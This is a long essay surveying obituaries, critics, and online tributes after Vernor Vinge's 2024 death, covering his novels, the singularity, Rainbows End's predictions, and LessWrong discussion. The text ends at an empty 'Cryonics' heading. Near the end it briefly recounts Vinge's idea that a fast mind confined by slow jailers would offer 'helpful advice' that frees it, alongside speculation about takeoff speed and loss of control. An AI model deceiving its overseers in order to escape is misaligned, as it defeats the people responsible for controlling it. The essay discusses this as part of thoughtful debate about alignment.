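Ars Technica called Vinge "father of the tech singularity" in its headline, and Wired reprinted the article. The line under the headline, according to a copy of the summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, went further and credited him with "a sci-fi concept that drives AI researchers". "Sci-fi concept" is slightly misleading, because Vinge presented the idea in nonfiction, as a forecast. Ars Technica supported the larger claim, that the concept drives researchers, by tracing a line of influence from Vinge to Kurzweil, and from Kurzweil's books to people working at OpenAI.

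Kurzweil's acknowledgement of Vinge is good evidence for the first half of that line. But it dates from 2005, ten years before OpenAI was founded, so it can't support the second half. That would require people at OpenAI to say that they had read Kurzweil and that it affected what they chose to work on. Some of them very likely had read him, since *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller, but they may have done so because they already intended to work on AI.

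Popular Science made a similar claim, describing the leaders of the AI industry as "openly indebted" to Vinge's work, but it didn't name any of them or quote anyone acknowledging the debt.

Liptak's newsletter was a little more specific, citing the literary scholar Gerry Canavan on the currency of the singularity among people such as Kurzweil, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. Musk was one of OpenAI's founders and Thiel was among its first backers, so people close to the company knew the idea. This doesn't establish whether they got it from Vinge, Kurzweil or somebody else, or whether it affected their decision to fund OpenAI. The obituaries make it reasonable to believe that Vinge's idea was part of the culture in which OpenAI began, but they don't show that it drove the research.

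Liptak also admitted that he had picked up *A Deepness in the Sky* as a teenager and still hadn't read it decades later. He kept it on his list because of its influence and acclaim. Many people who wrote about Vinge that week, and many more who read about him, probably knew the word "singularity" and knew that the novels were important, but hadn't read them.

A short notice on another technology site, which took its news from Ars Technica, described the singularity theory but said that Vinge would probably be best known for his fiction.

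### San Diego, and the sequel that never came

The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) covered Vinge as a local figure, introducing him as a San Diego State University professor whose award-winning novels "helped foretell the rise and impact" of the internet, virtual reality and artificial intelligence. "Helped" is sensible because it allows for the contributions of Gibson and others, and "impact" is too, because Vinge was at his best writing about how people would live with a technology.

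The claim fits some of the novels better than others. *True Names* and *Rainbows End* are about networks and virtual worlds, and both have a character who is or may be an AI. But the two galactic novels that won Hugos contain no predictions about AI on Earth, and Vinge put his forecast of superhuman machines in his nonfiction. The same problem applies to Deadline's (2024) statement that his "expansive science fiction" had brought both the singularity and cyberspace to a wider audience. The fiction did this for cyberspace, but *Omni* and the 1993 essay did at least as much to popularize the singularity.

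In his 2006 review, Brand asked whether Rabbit, the powerful figure with a childish sense of humour in *Rainbows End*, was an artificial intelligence and, if so, what that meant for the future. He reported that Vinge was planning a sequel to explore the question. A contributor to *Vinge talks sequels*, a January 2009 thread on the science-fiction site Worlds Without End, passed on Vinge's remark that the book "cries out for a sequel", but added that the sequel might still be a decade away.

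He never published the sequel. His next and last novel, in 2011, was a sequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and his final short story came out in 2017. Brand and the thread show that he had a sequel in mind, but neither source records how much of it he wrote. His illness may be one reason it never appeared. Another may be the difficulty he had described since 1983, because a sequel that answered Brand's question might have had to show what an AI greater than its human characters wanted. By the time he died, chatbots had made many people wonder what they were talking to online, and Rabbit had become a more topical character than he was in 2006.

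### The headlines

The shortest notices had the least room for qualification, and TheWrap credited Vinge with popularizing the term "cyberspace", though William Gibson coined it. Boing Boing's *Hard SF master Vernor Vinge dead at 79* (2024) focused on his fiction and recommended that newcomers start with *True Names*, which "had it all". In the science-fiction press, Reactor put only his name and dates at the top of its obituary, and remarked that few writers get an obituary both there and in Popular Science.

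Headlines are useful to compare because the writer has to choose one reason for the reader to care. The table sorts eight of them by the role each gives Vinge.

| Outlet or author | Description in the headline | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Artdaily (New York Times) | "innovative science fiction novelist" | Novelist |
| Boing Boing | "Hard SF master" | Novelist |
| CoinDesk | "‘True Names’ Author" | Novelist |
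| San Diego Union-Tribune | "visionary sci-fi author who helped foretell the rise of internet and AI" | Prophet |
| Deadline | "Credited With Insights Into ‘The Singularity’ And ‘Cyberspace’" | Prophet |
| San Juan (Legacy.com) | "cyberspace pioneering sci-fi author" | Prophet |
| Popular Science | "influential sci-fi author who warned of AI ‘Singularity’" | Prophet |
| Ars Technica, via Slashdot | "Father of the Tech Singularity" | Founder, but of the idea |

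All of the eight headlines except Ars Technica's identify Vinge as a science fiction writer, including the four that present him as a prophet. None says that he started concern about AI risk. "Father of the Tech Singularity" makes him the founder of an idea, but people can believe in the singularity without worrying about it, and Kurzweil mostly looks forward to it. Popular Science came nearest with "warned", but that word doesn't imply that he was the first to give the warning or that anyone acted on it.

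Eight headlines are too few to support much more than that. They are all in English and mostly from American outlets, and San Juan relied partly on Popular Science. Some of the labels are debatable. Deadline's headline calls Vinge a "Hugo Award-Winner" before it mentions his insights, so it could be grouped with the novelists, which would make them the largest group. CoinDesk's could move the other way, because the line beneath it calls him "prophetic about the age of artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency".

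## Science-fiction writers, critics and fans on Vinge the novelist

Most people in science fiction had been reading Vinge for decades, so they had less need than the newspapers to explain the singularity and more to say about his books. Nearly all thought he was a very good novelist. They disagreed about which books were good, how well he wrote about people, and whether anyone outside the field would remember him for his fiction.

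### What they admired

Michael Swanwick, an American science-fiction writer, barely knew Vinge and wrote about him as a reader. In *Vernor Vinge Has Left The Galaxy* (2024), a post on his blog Flogging Babel, he called Vinge at his best "the very beau ideal of the science fiction writer" because he embodied new ideas in engaging plots. Swanwick's examples were the galaxy divided into Zones of Thought and a city whose buses routinely carry sensors to catch new diseases early. The Zones are almost certainly impossible, and a whole plot depends on them. A reader could easily miss the sensors, but details like that make an invented city feel like a place where someone has to manage public health.

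Swanwick expected people to remember Vinge mostly for the singularity and a little for cyberspace. He wrote that Vinge portrayed cyberspace "years before" Gibson named it, though the gap was about a year. Swanwick thought people should celebrate Vinge chiefly for his novels. A few days earlier he had brought a copy of *Rainbows End* home from a conference for his son, who was delighted, and he wanted people to remember Vinge with the same delight.

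In Black Gate's *Vernor Vinge, October 2, 1944 — March 20, 2024*, the critic Rich Horton read Vinge's first published story, "Apartness" (1965), as a powerful indictment of apartheid in South Africa. The newspapers had more or less begun their accounts of Vinge's career with *True Names*, but when it appeared he had been publishing for sixteen years and had two novels out. Horton admitted that he began to notice Vinge in the late 1970s partly as the husband of Joan D. Vinge, whose stories excited him.

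Horton's favourite work by Vinge, or close to it, is "The Blabber" (1988), a novella that few other tributes mention. It is set in an early version of the Zones of Thought universe, and Vinge introduced it as a "test flight" for novels he hoped to write there. Horton thought that Vinge's skill as a writer had kept growing, and that these stories had emotionally powerful characters, both human and alien, and "effective and sometimes beautiful prose". He also enjoyed the ideas that were "crazy, likely impossible", such as the bobbles and the Zones. Readers who value Vinge only for his predictions have to ignore these ideas, since nobody expects them to come true. Horton would have made Vinge a Grand Master, an honour that SFWA gives to living writers for a lifetime's work.

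The best literary argument for Vinge predates the tributes. In Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008), the novelist Jo Walton argued that *A Deepness in the Sky* would not be a tragedy on its own, but becomes one for anybody who has read *A Fire Upon the Deep* and so knows things about the universe that the characters will never find out. In the other examples she could think of, the audience's knowledge comes from history or myth, while Vinge's readers get it entirely from a universe he made up.

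The SF Encyclopedia reads the book the same way and explains how the trick works. The whole story happens close to the border of the Beyond, where the spiders' great inventor might have found joy. At the end, the surviving humans choose the wrong direction for their next journey.

This effect depends on which of the two novels people read first. In *The late great Vernor Vinge*, a guide for new readers, Grossberg (2024) suggested starting with *A Deepness in the Sky* because its events come first. The plot still makes sense that way, but the reader knows as little as the characters and misses the tragedy Walton admired.

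The science-fiction bloggers who thought in March 2024 that driverless cars were still to come also picked out intelligence amplification as a theme of Vinge's fiction. The newspaper obituaries left it out almost entirely. Earlier stories about cyborgs had mostly given people stronger bodies or made them doubt who they were. Vinge tried from the beginning, with "Bookworm, Run!", to imagine what it would be like to think better. The bloggers followed this theme through the uploaded minds of *True Names*, the partnership of people and machines in *The Peace War*, the Tines of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (doglike aliens who are intelligent only in packs) and the altered brains of *A Deepness in the Sky*.

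The bloggers' boldest reading concerns Trixia Bonsol, a translator in *A Deepness in the Sky* whose captors alter her brain chemistry so that she cares only about translating. At the end of the novel she has the chance to be changed back but decides to stay as she is, and the bloggers saw this as a quiet defence of autistic people's independence. That reading is generous, because her captors changed her by force, and a mind altered to love one task might well choose that task again. Vinge had listed minds devoted to a single task in the 1993 essay, among the disturbing things superhuman intelligence might bring. The scene is more interesting than a plain endorsement would be, because it is hard to say whether Trixia chooses freely.

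### Coldness and the weaker books

In his March 2024 essay in Noahpinion, Noah Smith wrote that Vinge's characters have an emotional depth "very few sci-fi authors can match". He thought *Marooned in Realtime* had in many ways the best characterization and storytelling of any Vinge novel. SF Encyclopedia describes the background to that book and its predecessor as "depicted with Vinge's usual coldness".

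These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because a reader can be moved by the characters and still find their universe cold. The encyclopedia criticises the world behind the characters, and describes Vinge as having always combined excitement about technology with a sense that individual lives were bleak. Smith is discussing the characters themselves, and he also called the world of these two books "hauntingly lonely".

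Other complaints are harder to reconcile with the tributes. Russ Allbery, who reviews books on his own website, reread *A Fire Upon the Deep* and decided he had remembered so little of it because it "just isn't that well-written of a story", although he thought some of its ideas were brilliant. He allowed that a second reading can be unfair to a book whose pleasure lies in discovery. That is a risk for a novelist of ideas, since the Zones of Thought can only surprise a reader once. But plenty of fans reread Vinge's books anyway. One who commented on File 770 had read *The Peace War* and *Marooned in Realtime* "to pieces". Another objected that calling his work hard science fiction undersold how central the characters were.

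Critics found more fault with the rest of his work. *A Book to Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction* (2017), a column that praises *A Fire Upon the Deep* without reserve, calls the early stories "more thoughtful than emotional". SF Encyclopedia calls *True Names* "intermittently tangled" and criticizes Vinge's repeated use of heroes with seemingly paranormal powers. It also finds his last novel, *The Children of the Sky*, inconclusive. In 2006, Publishers Weekly thought *Rainbows End* had dazzling technology but lacked dramatic tension.

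The political scientist Henry Farrell gave the bluntest assessment. In *Vico's Singularity*, published on Programmable Mutter some weeks after Vinge's death, he called *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky* "very good" and said the other novels ranged from "just fine" to "yikes!" The tributes were gentler, but their recommendations also implied a ranking. Smith put *The Children of the Sky* at the end of his reading list, along with any short stories the reader had left, and Horton only noted its existence. Hardly anyone disputed the quality of the two novels Farrell praised, though Allbery disputed that of the first. *Rainbows End* divided readers most, and one File 770 fan called it underrated despite its Hugo.

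### The official notices and the argument over his politics

The science-fiction institutions published shorter notices, and two of them mentioned the singularity before the books, much as the newspapers had. Locus said Vinge was noted for the concept and known for his "gripping hard science fiction". SFWA mentioned the singularity before naming any of his novels. SF Encyclopedia's news notice put the space opera first.

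Vinge's 1983 *Omni* article described the singularity as a point past which people could not foresee events. SFWA instead wrote that he had suggested a point of no return, after which humans could not turn back from the decisions of the intelligences they had created. Loss of control over machines is a major theme of his 1993 essay and of later writing about AI risk, and SFWA seems to have read it back into the 1983 article.

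Most of SFWA's notice is about Vinge's kindness. The novelist Cory Doctorow recalled his first signing, where he sat beside Vinge with a magazine that had just printed Doctorow's first story. Nobody wanted Doctorow's signature, and the queue for Vinge stretched out of the hall. Afterwards Vinge told him that he still did events nobody came to, and that even one visitor made an event a success. Fans on File 770 included a former student who had learned assembly language from Vinge and a man who remembered a night on a boat in San Diego harbour, when Vinge and others thought up new ways to destroy the world.

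The Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives the Prometheus Awards to fiction about freedom, claimed Vinge as one of its own. It had honoured *True Names*, "The Ungoverned", *Marooned in Realtime* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, and in 2014 it gave him a lifetime achievement award. Its notice *RIP Vernor Vinge* describes the main enemy in *True Names* as the United States government. William Stoddard, who presented the 2014 award, commented under Horton's piece in Black Gate and contrasted Vinge's outlaws, who are up against the government and especially the tax authorities, with those in *Neuromancer*, who struggle against a huge corporation. Neither the notice nor Stoddard's comment mentions the novella's runaway AI.

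Smith thought that Vinge had started as a staunch libertarian and changed his mind. In *The Peace War* (1984), independent inventors defeat bureaucrats who try to suppress technology. Fifteen years later, in *A Deepness in the Sky*, brilliant inventors still appear, but they depend on the military for money and support. Societies in that novel swing between anarchy and totalitarianism and prosper only in between. By *Rainbows End*, the military is protecting peaceful progress from terrorists.

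The Libertarian Futurist Society gave *A Deepness in the Sky* its award for best novel, so its members clearly read the book differently. Grossberg, the society's founder, reads it as a story in which free traders sustain civilization and centralized power threatens it. A reader who commented on the society's notice quoted a passage that supports Grossberg's reading, about a regime in which "every embedded computing system, down to a child's rattle, was a governance utility". The novel describes this as the most extreme form of social control ever invented. Both readings have good support, because Vinge could fear total control and still think that inventors need a patron. However, none of the four works the society honoured is later than 1999, which may be significant.

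The bloggers had originally written that Vinge was never as reactionary as some libertarian fans wanted him to be. After a co-founder of the society objected that he had never come across such libertarians, they changed "libertarian" to "right-wing" and explained that they had meant some people on Twitter.

### Scoring *Rainbows End*

Vinge published *Rainbows End* in 2006 and set it in 2025, so readers can check its predictions. The bloggers did so a year early and counted three hits and three misses. The table compares their verdicts with how things stood once 2025 had ended.

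| In the novel | The bloggers' mark, March 2024 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless broadband almost everywhere | Hit | Ordinary |
| Small payments, as with Uber | Hit | Ordinary |
| Hackers who track people by the signals from their devices | Hit | A familiar risk |
| Augmented reality in constant use | Not yet | On sale, but marginal in daily life |
| Driverless cars | Not yet | Working as taxis in several American cities |
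| A cure for Alzheimer's disease | Not yet | No cure, though some drugs slow the early decline a little |

The bloggers slightly overstated how close real products had come to the novel's augmented reality. They wrote of goggles, but Vinge's characters need hardly any visible equipment. Almost everybody in the book sees the world through advanced contact lenses, as Boise State Public Radio (2012) told its listeners before an interview with him. An engineer can call up a blueprint by looking at a machine, and a doctor can see a patient's temperature.

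Opinions of the novel's augmented-reality forecast have also changed over the years. In 2013 a reviewer at Kara.Reviews, a book-review site, considered Google Glass the first step towards Vinge's lenses and called 2025 a "totally realistic" date. In December 2025 *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025*, a post on a blog about roleplaying games, suggested that the world might look much more like the novel in the 2040s or 2050s. The expected date had slipped by decades, mostly because people had chosen not to wear computers on their faces.

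The computer scientist Daniel Lemire assessed the novel's predictions ten years before the year in which it is set. Lemire (2015) thought that Amazon's delivery drones were "right on target" for 2025. He was much less sure whether AI would ever be able to search through old books and report back coherently, and said only "Maybe". Although Lemire knew the field well, the prediction he doubted fared better. In 2025, Amazon was delivering parcels by drone in only a few places, while language models summarized books for anyone who asked, though not always accurately.

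In March 2024, nobody listed the shredding of the university library among the predictions Vinge had got right. According to Fortune (2026), court records revealed in 2025 that the AI company Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and discarded what was left, to build a digital library for training its models. This closely resembles Vinge's scene, although Anthropic bought its books and the project in the novel destroys a library that people still use. But SF Encyclopedia describes the scene as "blackly comic", and Vinge may well have been mocking a kind of efficiency he disliked rather than making a forecast.

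Some of Vinge's most accurate predictions were jokes or asides of this sort. In "The Accomplice" (1967), someone steals time on a mainframe computer to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. *Marooned in Realtime*, written in the mid-1980s, mentions in passing a big-budget film of the same book from around the turn of the century. The first of Peter Jackson's films came out in 2001. Vinge had guessed that George Lucas would direct it, and *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* describes that mistake as fondly as it does the correct date.

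The scoring is a fairly weak measure of Vinge's foresight. Admirers picked the items after they knew how most of them had turned out, and weighted them equally. A fair test would list all the novel's predictions for 2025 and compare them with what other informed people expected in 2006. Some predictions were also easier than others. Wireless networks were already spreading in 2006, although the iPhone was still a year away, so a writer who extended that trend deserves less credit than one who foresaw how strangers would earn small sums from each other.

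Scoring predictions is even less useful for judging *Rainbows End* as a novel. The cure for Alzheimer's counts as a miss, but Vinge needed it for the story because it lets the reader learn about the new world along with Robert Gu. The novel would be no better if doctors had found a cure in 2024. The three correct predictions are mostly background, and a dull book could have made them too.

*Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* better describes what *Rainbows End* does well. It praises Vinge for seeing how education and careers might change when everyone has data all around them, how children pick up technology in ways they can't explain, and how online fans might become a power in their own right. These observations are about people and do not depend on the lenses. It advises writers that it is better to be "interesting and wrong than boring and right". When the novel was new, a reviewer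 in the online magazine *Strange Horizons* read it as a political thriller about the worries of the time over personal and state security. On that reading, Vinge was partly writing about 2006, so the arrival of 2025 could not prove him wrong.

### A household word

The bloggers thought Vinge would never be a household name outside science fiction because his writing was too fannish. They meant this affectionately and added that he was one of their own. Swanwick wrote on the same day that Vinge had taken the singularity, an obscure idea of the mathematician John von Neumann's, and made it "a household word".

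Both can be right, since people can pick up a word without learning who spread it. The novelist John Scalzi, whom Reactor quoted, wrote that the singularity had become so common in science fiction and the technology industry that "it doesn't feel like it has a progenitor". A reader commented on Smith's Noahpinion essay that they had always thought Kurzweil came up with it.

The bloggers' explanation for his limited fame is less convincing, because plenty of fannish writers have become famous, usually with help from film or television. Smith was still urging producers to adapt the Zones of Thought books in 2024. Vinge also wrote little. Horton counted about thirty stories and eight novels, and the novels came out over 42 years. *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* each came seven years after his previous book, long enough for casual readers to forget him.

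Vinge's reputation within science fiction does not depend on everyone having read him. Liptak still had not opened his copy of *A Deepness in the Sky*, but he saw "plenty of roads leading back to Vinge" from the writers who had shaped his understanding of the genre. His testimony is secondhand, though influence often spreads that way. Smith made more specific comparisons, likening Vinge's hibernating spiders to the Trisolarans of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and the spider world of Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Children of Time*. The similarities are easy to see, but Smith gave no evidence that either writer took anything from Vinge, and two writers imagining a planet with a terrible climate might think of hibernation independently.

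Farrell expected people to remember Vinge for his arguments about the singularity, and Swanwick feared much the same. Smith tried to connect Vinge's reputations as a novelist and as a thinker about the singularity by claiming that his fiction was what made him "the father of the Singularity". *True Names* gives this claim some support, because it impressed computer scientists so much that several wrote essays about it. But the word "singularity" owes at least as much to his nonfiction.

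## LessWrong and the transhumanists

Kaj Sotala (2024), in *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Technological Singularity", dies at 79*, told LessWrong of the death on 21 March, the day after it happened. Sotala, a Finnish writer who has done research on AI risk, quoted Ars Technica at length and added little except that, if the site had a black bar, this would be the time to use it. (Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, puts a black bar across the top of its pages when someone important in computing dies.)

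The people who replied already knew what the singularity was, and some of them expected to live through it. One regretted never having met Vinge and called him a great influence "on the path to rationality". Another wrote only "Singularituri te salutant", roughly "those about to reach the singularity salute you", a play on "those about to die salute you", the words with which Roman gladiators are supposed to have greeted the emperor.

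In an older LessWrong discussion, a reader asked a post's author to describe Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist. The reader explained that people often dismissed AI risk as "straight out of science fiction" and that the academic title would probably help. The author made the change. Swanwick wanted people to celebrate Vinge chiefly for his novels, but on LessWrong they could make his warning harder to believe.

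### The long memorial comment

The longest reply came from someone who had met Vinge several times and called him a "major influence over the entire culture" of LessWrong. The commenter's main example was the word "godshatter", from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the novel, one of the godlike Powers packs as much of its knowledge and purpose as it can into the head of a human, Pham Nuwen, and "godshatter" is Vinge's name for these fragments. The commenter linked to an essay that uses the word without defining it, almost certainly "Thou Art Godshatter" (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selects only for reproduction but has left people with many separate desires, for things such as music and sweet food, which they now value for their own sake.

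The word "godshatter" is good evidence that people on the forum knew *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but weaker evidence that they took their ideas from it, because Yudkowsky changed the meaning a good deal and could have made his argument without the word. In the novel, a Power has a plan and deliberately puts pieces of it into Pham, while Yudkowsky applied the word to human values, which evolution produced without a plan.

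The commenter also remembered Vinge changing his prediction in talks in the mid-2000s. His old line was that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, but in these talks he gave the years as 2012 and 2035. If this memory is right, people who hold Vinge to 2030 are using a deadline that he had already extended by five years.

The commenter then made a forecast in the same form, saying they would be surprised if the event were "publicly and visibly known" to have happened before June 2024 or after about 2029. This window is about five years wide, compared with Vinge's twenty-five, and it opened less than three months after the comment appeared. The commenter gave no reasons for either date. A superhuman system that a laboratory kept secret would satisfy Vinge's 1993 forecast but not this one, which requires the event to be publicly known.

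The commenter also mentioned a far more exact prediction by the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who picked Friday 13 November 2026. The commenter described this as the day on which the world's GDP would become infinite, but von Foerster and his colleagues were writing in 1960 about population. They had noticed that population grew faster the larger it became. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which ordinary exponential growth never does. The growth rate began to fall within a decade or so, and the curve stopped fitting the data. Vinge, by contrast, did not expect any quantity to become infinite.

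### The novels as guides to the present

The commenter read *Rainbows End* as the story of a slow takeoff. AI improves gradually and in many places at once, so for some years it scatters "treasures" among ordinary people before the future becomes unpredictable. Medicine is the best example. In the novel, Alzheimer's disease and ageing each have many causes, which researchers learn to fix one at a time, so a patient's recovery depends on which faults they happen to have. Robert Gu is lucky and regains his whole mind and much of his youth, becoming a sort of "elderly teenager". The commenter even defended the least likely part of the plot, in which an old man is sent to high school. It gives Vinge an excuse for an adventure, but the commenter thought it might also be a sensible way to help someone who has lost years to dementia rejoin a changed society.

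This fits what Vinge said about soft takeoffs in his 2005 talk, a year before the novel came out. But if cures arrive one at a time, a lot depends on which disease a person has and when. Vinge had Parkinson's, which still had no cure. The commenter planned to reread the book and expected it to be heartbreaking. They also suspected that Vinge had been writing about something "close to home" in 2006, though they claimed no special insight.

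On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader who came to *A Deepness in the Sky* and *A Fire Upon the Deep* after Vinge's death thought that language models had changed how both books read. In the first, a trading civilization has stored so much old software that it can solve almost any problem if someone finds the right program, and searching for it is a full-time job. This reminded the reader of prompt engineering, the craft of wording a request so that a language model gives a useful answer. Both tasks take skill to get at knowledge that already exists. The comparison works less well for the results, because somebody wrote each program in the archive, while a language model composes new answers that nobody may ever have checked.

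The same reader thought that one premise of *A Deepness in the Sky* had aged badly. The slaveholders in the novel alter human minds because machines are too rigid and uncreative for the work, an assumption that was reasonable in 1999 but is harder to accept after 2022. The reader found the slaves themselves more topical than Vinge could have intended. Like language models, they can be both obsessive and strangely human, and their masters have trouble getting them to do what the masters actually want.

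### Telling good gods from bad ones

The most original part of the memorial comment is an idea that Vinge seems never to have published. The commenter heard him speak to a little over a dozen people in a classroom at San Diego State University in about 2009. Vinge had become interested in treating fantasy themes, such as demonology, as hard science fiction. He thought a key problem would be telling the good entities from the bad ones.

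Summoning a spirit poses much the same difficulty as consulting a superhuman machine, because in both cases the person cannot follow the other mind's reasoning. The commenter considered older answers, such as the biblical advice to know beings "by their fruits", but this helps only after the harm is done. Some programmers would rather build the mind from scratch so that they know it is good, but this does not help someone who meets a mind that somebody else built.

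Vinge suggested judging the being by what it does with the people who come to it. Bad beings nearly always try to pull people deeper into their influence, while good ones send them away better off and free to go where they like. The commenter described the bad beings as making themselves a firmer part of a person's "OODA loop", the American fighter pilot John Boyd's term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The commenter drew the general rule that, other things being equal, it is bad to make others more and more dependent on oneself, and credited Vinge with this insight into alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend.

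One reader called this profound and asked whether Vinge had ever published a version. Vinge's own list of his nonfiction shows nothing between a 2007 talk and two talks in 2010. It links to a recording of "Species of Mind", a talk he gave to a student computing club at San Diego State in 2013, but nobody in the thread connected that talk with the one the commenter remembered. The attribution therefore depends on one listener's memory after fifteen years. The idea may well be Vinge's, but the commenter supplied the wording, including the remark that bad beings "optimize for engagement".

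Another reader liked the principle at first but began to doubt it after talking with a friend. The objection was that children influence nearly everything their parents notice and decide, yet nobody thinks this makes them evil, and that people in love want their partners to need them. The reader partly answered this in the same reply by noting that parents want their children to leave eventually, and lovers, one hopes, want each other to become stronger. But the reader still found the principle less solid than it had first appeared.

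The proposed fix was to pay less attention to how *much* of someone's life a thing takes up and more to what it does to their thinking. A harmful influence keeps a person agitated, reacting to each stimulus without reflecting, so that they barely observe or decide. The objector recognized this state from slot machines and TikTok and thought psychologists called it "dark flow", but suspected it was only part of the problem. Some ideologies also stop people thinking, and the objector wanted to count those as maximizing engagement too.

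The repair deals with the children but loses something valuable in the original. An adviser that was always calm and encouraged careful thought would pass the new test even if people gradually became unable to manage without it. It would fail Vinge's version, because those people would not be leaving stronger. The objector's own remark about parents suggests a simpler amendment, judging a relationship by whether it leaves the weaker side more capable over time. A baby's complete dependence is then harmless, because it normally ends.

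No version of the test deals well with deception. Vinge had argued in 1993 that a fast mind locked up by slow jailers would offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Such a mind might appear good until it escaped, since its jailers would learn from it every day. *A Fire Upon the Deep* raises another problem for the principle. The Blight plainly fails the test because it takes over those who deal with it, but the Power that opposes the Blight doesn't leave Pham Nuwen stronger either. It puts its own purposes in his mind, and he dies carrying them out.

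### The squandered warning

The bleakest reply in the thread came from another commenter, who had found *A Fire Upon the Deep* "literally life-changing". They credited Vinge with drawing attention to the singularity very early and with great skill, and with urging people to think about it strategically, but wrote that the world had "largely squandered the opportunity he gave us".

The commenter thought it lucky that anybody like Vinge had existed, and wondered how many "Everett branches" had such a person. The phrase comes from the physicist Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps dividing into branches with different histories. Our branch got a clear and gripping account of the problem decades in advance, yet in the commenter's view it is approaching the singularity with "little forethought or preparation". Branches without that warning have probably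 done no better. The commenter therefore could not say which was sadder, the news of Vinge's death or what the wasted warning implied "about our world and others". The argument doesn't depend on Everett's physics, because someone who believes in only one universe can still ask how well humanity would have done without the warning and reach the same gloomy answer.

Vinge did give the warning. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, a copy of which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he asked whether progress toward superhuman intelligence was avoidable and, if not, whether people could guide events. Governments and the heads of the large laboratories said little in public about extinction until 2023, when the thirty years in his forecast had already passed.

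But the thirty years were an opportunity only if people could have used them. Nobody in 1993 knew that the most capable AI systems of 2024 would come from training on huge amounts of text, so technical work on controlling AI might have aimed at the wrong kind of machine. Laws and international agreements depend less on such details, and an earlier start might have helped more there. Officials had reasons to wait, though. Vinge had given a window of twenty-five years and admitted that the event might never happen, and other enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for decades. The commenter did not say how the world should have prepared, so it is hard to judge how much time it wasted.

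### What Vinge thought people could do

Vinge would probably have been sceptical about the laws. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a tribute by Max More, a philosopher and one of the founders of modern transhumanism, includes part of a 1997 interview with Vinge. More's wife, the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, had asked whether people should push for the singularity or try to prevent it. Vinge answered that prevention was "essentially futile", because whoever abstained would lose. He had made much the same argument in 1993.

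Vinge also thought that governments could do little to hurry the singularity. He said that a crash programme would probably not beat a large number of independent researchers, and that governments had already wasted huge sums trying to force technologies forward. This half of his answer has held up less well. The progress that made his obituaries topical came largely from a few private companies that spent very heavily on computing power, although he had been talking about a government programme.

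Vinge told Vita-More that his estimate of the date had not changed, and that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2004 (2005 in the essay) or after 2030. If his estimate slipped, as the LessWrong commenter remembered, it must have done so later. He also called the singularity only "one of the more plausible scenarios".

That spring, the entrepreneur David Orban published another old interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), an edited transcript of a conversation from 31 March 2008. He asked Vinge about a public backlash against AI research. Orban thought that clumsy politics had only pushed genetically modified food and stem-cell research into places where they were harder to control. Vinge agreed that attempts at suppression almost always failed. He said they left a technology to elites or the military, and left the planning to self-appointed experts who were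 often "self-selected for incompetence".

Vinge was wary of planning in general because nobody could tell which developments were most dangerous. Thinking about this reduced some people to "quivering inaction" and turned others into fanatics for suppression. He preferred to rely on the public. Hundreds of millions of people were already online, nearly all of them well-meaning and many clever and educated, and he thought together they had more wisdom than any elite. He also trusted free markets, in which people back their judgement with their own money.

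This attractive answer doesn't fit well with Vinge's other beliefs. In 1993 he argued that competition would drive people to build superhuman machines even if every government feared them. Goodwill doesn't remove that pressure, because a well-meaning company may still build the machine to keep a worse company from building it first. The public also needs time to form a view, but Vinge told Orban that the whole transition might take about a hundred hours.

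He found that possibility "very scary" and said that most of his friends thought it wildly unlikely. He defended it with a version of the evolutionary comparison from his 1993 essay. Stone Age people could work out a new way of hunting within one lifetime, too fast for the animals around them to adapt.

Vinge's second example was the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread across the internet in January 2003. He recalled that it took about twenty minutes to reach nearly every machine it could infect. Researchers who studied the worm found that it reached more than 90 per cent of those machines in ten minutes. Slammer shows how quickly a program can copy itself, but every copy was identical. A hard takeoff would require a program to become more intelligent as it spread, and Slammer is no evidence that this can happen in an afternoon.

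### Riding the curve

Vinge gave both interviewers the same analogy for the singularity. He told Vita-More that you could bring Mark Twain forward to 1997 and explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and that he would probably love it. A goldfish brought forward the same way would stay "permanently clueless". In the analogy, people can understand the results of ordinary technical progress, as Twain could, but would understand the world after the singularity no better than the goldfish would understand 1997.

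The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the weak point in this as soon as he heard the term. Vinge told Orban that he and Moravec first met at the 1982 conference where Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel. Moravec agreed with everything except the name. He said the change would seem incomprehensible only to those who stayed behind, and Vinge remembered him saying, "I intend to ride that curve." A person who became more intelligent at the same pace as the machines would find each step as clear as the last.

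Vinge granted much of this. He still held that people cannot understand minds greater than their own, but he told Orban that this might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. On this view, the point beyond which people cannot understand the future recedes as their intelligence grows. For transhumanists, this is the main attraction of the idea. The obituary writers who left out intelligence amplification described the singularity only as it would appear to people who had not become smarter.

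Vinge also told Vita-More what he guessed becoming posthuman might be like. He thought art might be among the first posthumans' greatest pleasures, because so much of it would be new. A modern poet knows that Homer and Shakespeare came first, but neither of them attempted anything that needs more than human ability. He also considered whether the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no larger than a person's. Most of what happens in a human mind is already unconscious, and a superhuman mind might just have much more unconscious activity. He was much more cheerful than in his essay of four years earlier, perhaps because he was talking about people becoming posthuman and not about machines replacing them.

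### Cryonics

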